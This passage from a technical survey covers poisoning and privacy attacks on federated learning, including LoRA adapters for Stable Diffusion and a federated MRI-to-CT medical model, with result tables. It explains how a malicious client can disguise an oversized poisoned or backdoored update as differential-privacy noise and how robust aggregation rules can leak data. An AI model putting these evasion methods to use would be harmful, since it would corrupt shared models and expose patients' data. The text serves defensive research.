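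Noise from local differential privacy can hide a poisoned update even when the server sees every upload. With a batch of 16 and σ = 1, DP-SGD adds noise with a standard deviation of C/16 to each of the 797,184 numbers in the Flower example's adapter. The resulting noise vector has a length of about 56C, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most C.

A malicious client can leave out the noise and send a poisoned update of length 56C. Its length and its distance from other updates look normal, because honest updates are almost entirely noise in random directions. With ten equal clients, the poison contributes 5.6C to the average, while the honest clients' real gradients contribute at most 0.9C. NODE creates a milder version of the problem. If each uploaded vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the true gradient, two clients with identical gradients upload vectors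 whose similarity to each other is only about 0.25.

Global differential privacy avoids this problem because the server itself clips each update, which limits the effect of oversized poisoned updates, and then adds noise that may drown out a weak backdoor. However, clients have to trust the server with their unprotected updates.

Poisoning defences can also make reconstruction easier. Krum publishes one client's update in place of the average, so every other client can analyse that client's adapter as if they had intercepted the upload. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of risk with a malicious client that wants other clients' pictures. The client subtracts one shared model from the next to get the combined update, then tries to reconstruct the pictures from it. It also sends harmful updates to slow training, because less-trained models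 leak more.

Ten clients trained small classifiers on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The attacker did best by reversing the signs of its updates. On MNIST, this cut the model's accuracy from 81.4% to 48.1% and gave the lowest reconstruction error of the three poisoning methods. When the attacker observed training without poisoning it, Krum, the median and two other robust aggregation rules also made its reconstructions more accurate than they were with no defence. Local differential privacy did so during the first 20 rounds, apparently because the noise slowed training. Defences that helped the attacker improved its reconstructions by 10% to 15%.

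The absolute amount of leakage was small. In the first round, the attack's root mean squared error was 0.29 on MNIST and 0.33 on Fashion-MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey square would have an error of about 0.31 and 0.35. The attack did recover recognisable shapes in the example pictures, but differences of 10% to 15% at this error level do not establish that a defence exposed an identifiable picture. The defences also did not always increase leakage, since on Fashion-MNIST the median raised the reconstruction error when the attacker reversed its signs.

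### Ways to combine the two

The simplest compromise is to divide the clients into groups. The server receives a secure sum from each group and applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the sums. With 12 clients in groups of three, one malicious client spoils one sum out of four, which the median can handle. Two malicious clients in different groups spoil half the sums, and the median may then fail even though ten of the 12 clients are honest. Grouping also weakens privacy, because each client's update is summed with only two others instead of 11.

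Clients can instead attach a cryptographic proof that their A and B matrices stay below a size limit, without revealing the matrices. This stops them from scaling up a backdoored update past that limit. The proofs take extra computation and, like norm clipping, do not restrict an update's direction.

Servers could also run the robust rule on encrypted or divided data, so that none of them sees an individual upload. Ren and Zhang note that these methods add substantial communication and computation. Freezing A would reduce the computation, because the servers would compare only the B matrices. For ten clients with rank-4 adapters on Stable Diffusion v1.5, Krum's 45 comparisons would then take about 18 million multiplications on hidden numbers per round. Encrypted Krum would still publish one client's adapter, so a rule that averages several clients' adapters would be safer.

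Trusted hardware can run the checks in a protected part of the server's processor, where the operator cannot read the uploads. This takes less computation than working on encrypted data, but everyone has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Yue and colleagues recommend that future work test methods in which clients send only a randomised sign for each change. This limits each client's influence and can also provide differential privacy, but the server loses most of the information about the size of each change.

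### Both kinds of attack on one medical system

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) tested privacy attacks and poisoning on the same federated image system, FedSynthCT-Brain. The system turns an MRI scan of the head into a synthetic CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. Four centres, with 14 to 29 patients each, trained the model for 20 rounds, and a fifth, Centre E, was used only for testing. The model is a U-Net with 26.8 million parameters that produces a scan in one pass. It is not a diffusion model, and the clients trained all its parameters, without LoRA.

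The first attack used Deep Leakage from Gradients to reconstruct MRI slices from the gradients of single pictures. After 30,000 iterations, it recovered the rough shape of the head but no identifiable detail, with an SSIM of 0.16 and a PSNR of 11 dB. Raggio and colleagues describe this set-up as an upper bound on the risk because they used a batch size of one. That holds only for this old attack, since newer attacks that use a pretrained generator have done much better on other models.

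Membership inference was far more successful. The attack, FedMIA, checks whether a client's update points in the same direction as the gradient from a particular pair of MRI and CT scans, and compares the result with those for the other clients' updates. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99 at the four centres. Secure aggregation reduced the AUROC to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at centres A to D.

Raggio and colleagues call these values near-random, which is fair for three of the centres. At centre A, an attacker who reversed the ranking would get 0.77, so the score may still carry information, although a centre with only 15 patients could also produce such a value by chance. Secure aggregation had almost no effect on image quality, as expected of a method that leaves the sum unchanged. SSIM stayed the same at every centre, PSNR changed by at most 0.3 dB, and the mean absolute error changed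 as follows, in Hounsfield units (HU), the scale of CT brightness:

| Centre | Error without secure aggregation | Error with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92.9 | 87.0 |
| B | 122.9 | 121.2 |
| C | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| D | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| E | 102.4 | 100.6 |

In the poisoning tests, one centre at a time replaced 10%, 50% or 100% of the signal in its training scans with noise. The server used either FedAvg or the coordinate-wise median. Each cell gives the mean absolute error in HU for FedAvg, then for the median:

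| Poisoned centre, noise | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C | Error at D | Error at E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 / 89.2 | 118.8 / 108.6 | 95.0 / 98.1 | 69.4 / 74.1 | 107.1 / 108.6 |
| A, 10% | – | 124.2 / 115.3 | 94.3 / 97.1 | 70.5 / 75.6 | 110.9 / 110.6 |
| A, 50% | – | 140.4 / 117.1 | 106.5 / 97.3 | 92.7 / 80.7 | 121.6 / 115.5 |
| A, 100% | – | 208.2 / 124.1 | 215.4 / 104.1 | 210.6 / 91.5 | 192.3 / 115.2 |
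| B, 10% | 92.1 / 88.3 | – | 93.9 / 96.3 | 72.9 / 74.7 | 103.5 / 108.2 |
| B, 50% | 92.8 / 87.6 | – | 99.9 / 95.4 | 84.0 / 72.0 | 117.3 / 114.7 |
| B, 100% | 183.3 / 92.9 | – | 236.0 / 105.2 | 248.5 / 82.2 | 222.8 / 111.4 |
| C, 10% | 95.3 / 85.3 | 131.5 / 110.4 | – | 79.1 / 75.1 | 119.0 / 108.9 |
| C, 50% | 138.8 / 83.9 | 165.0 / 109.8 | – | 143.7 / 83.8 | 180.4 / 119.3 |
| C, 100% | 504.4 / 88.7 | 841.6 / 118.4 | – | 682.8 / 99.0 | 623.7 / 124.3 |
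| D, 10% | 94.9 / 86.9 | 134.5 / 113.3 | 98.8 / 94.7 | – | 120.5 / 108.5 |
| D, 50% | 186.3 / 83.1 | 228.7 / 109.6 | 181.9 / 96.3 | – | 207.0 / 113.6 |
| D, 100% | 764.9 / 85.0 | 790.0 / 122.5 | 740.3 / 126.6 | – | 787.0 / 130.6 |

Under FedAvg, pure noise from one centre made the shared model useless. The damage was worst when the noise came from C or D, the centres with the most patients and so the most weight. The median gave a lower error than FedAvg in all 32 comparisons at 50% and 100% noise, often close to the error without an attack. With pure noise from D, however, the error at C was still 29% above normal.

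At 10% noise, the median did better in only 11 of 16 comparisons. Raggio and colleagues suggest that such weak noise resembles the ordinary differences between scanners, and warn that it could distort radiation doses without anyone noticing. The attack was a simple one in which the poisoned centre trained as instructed on bad scans, without scaling its update or trying to imitate the other centres.

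Raggio and colleagues left out differential privacy because noise could reduce the accuracy of the CT values that determine the dose. They also left out Krum because it needs more clients than the four they had. They recommend secure aggregation and the median as complementary defences, but tested them separately. The four hospitals cannot simply use both, because computing the median requires each hospital's update, which secure aggregation hides.
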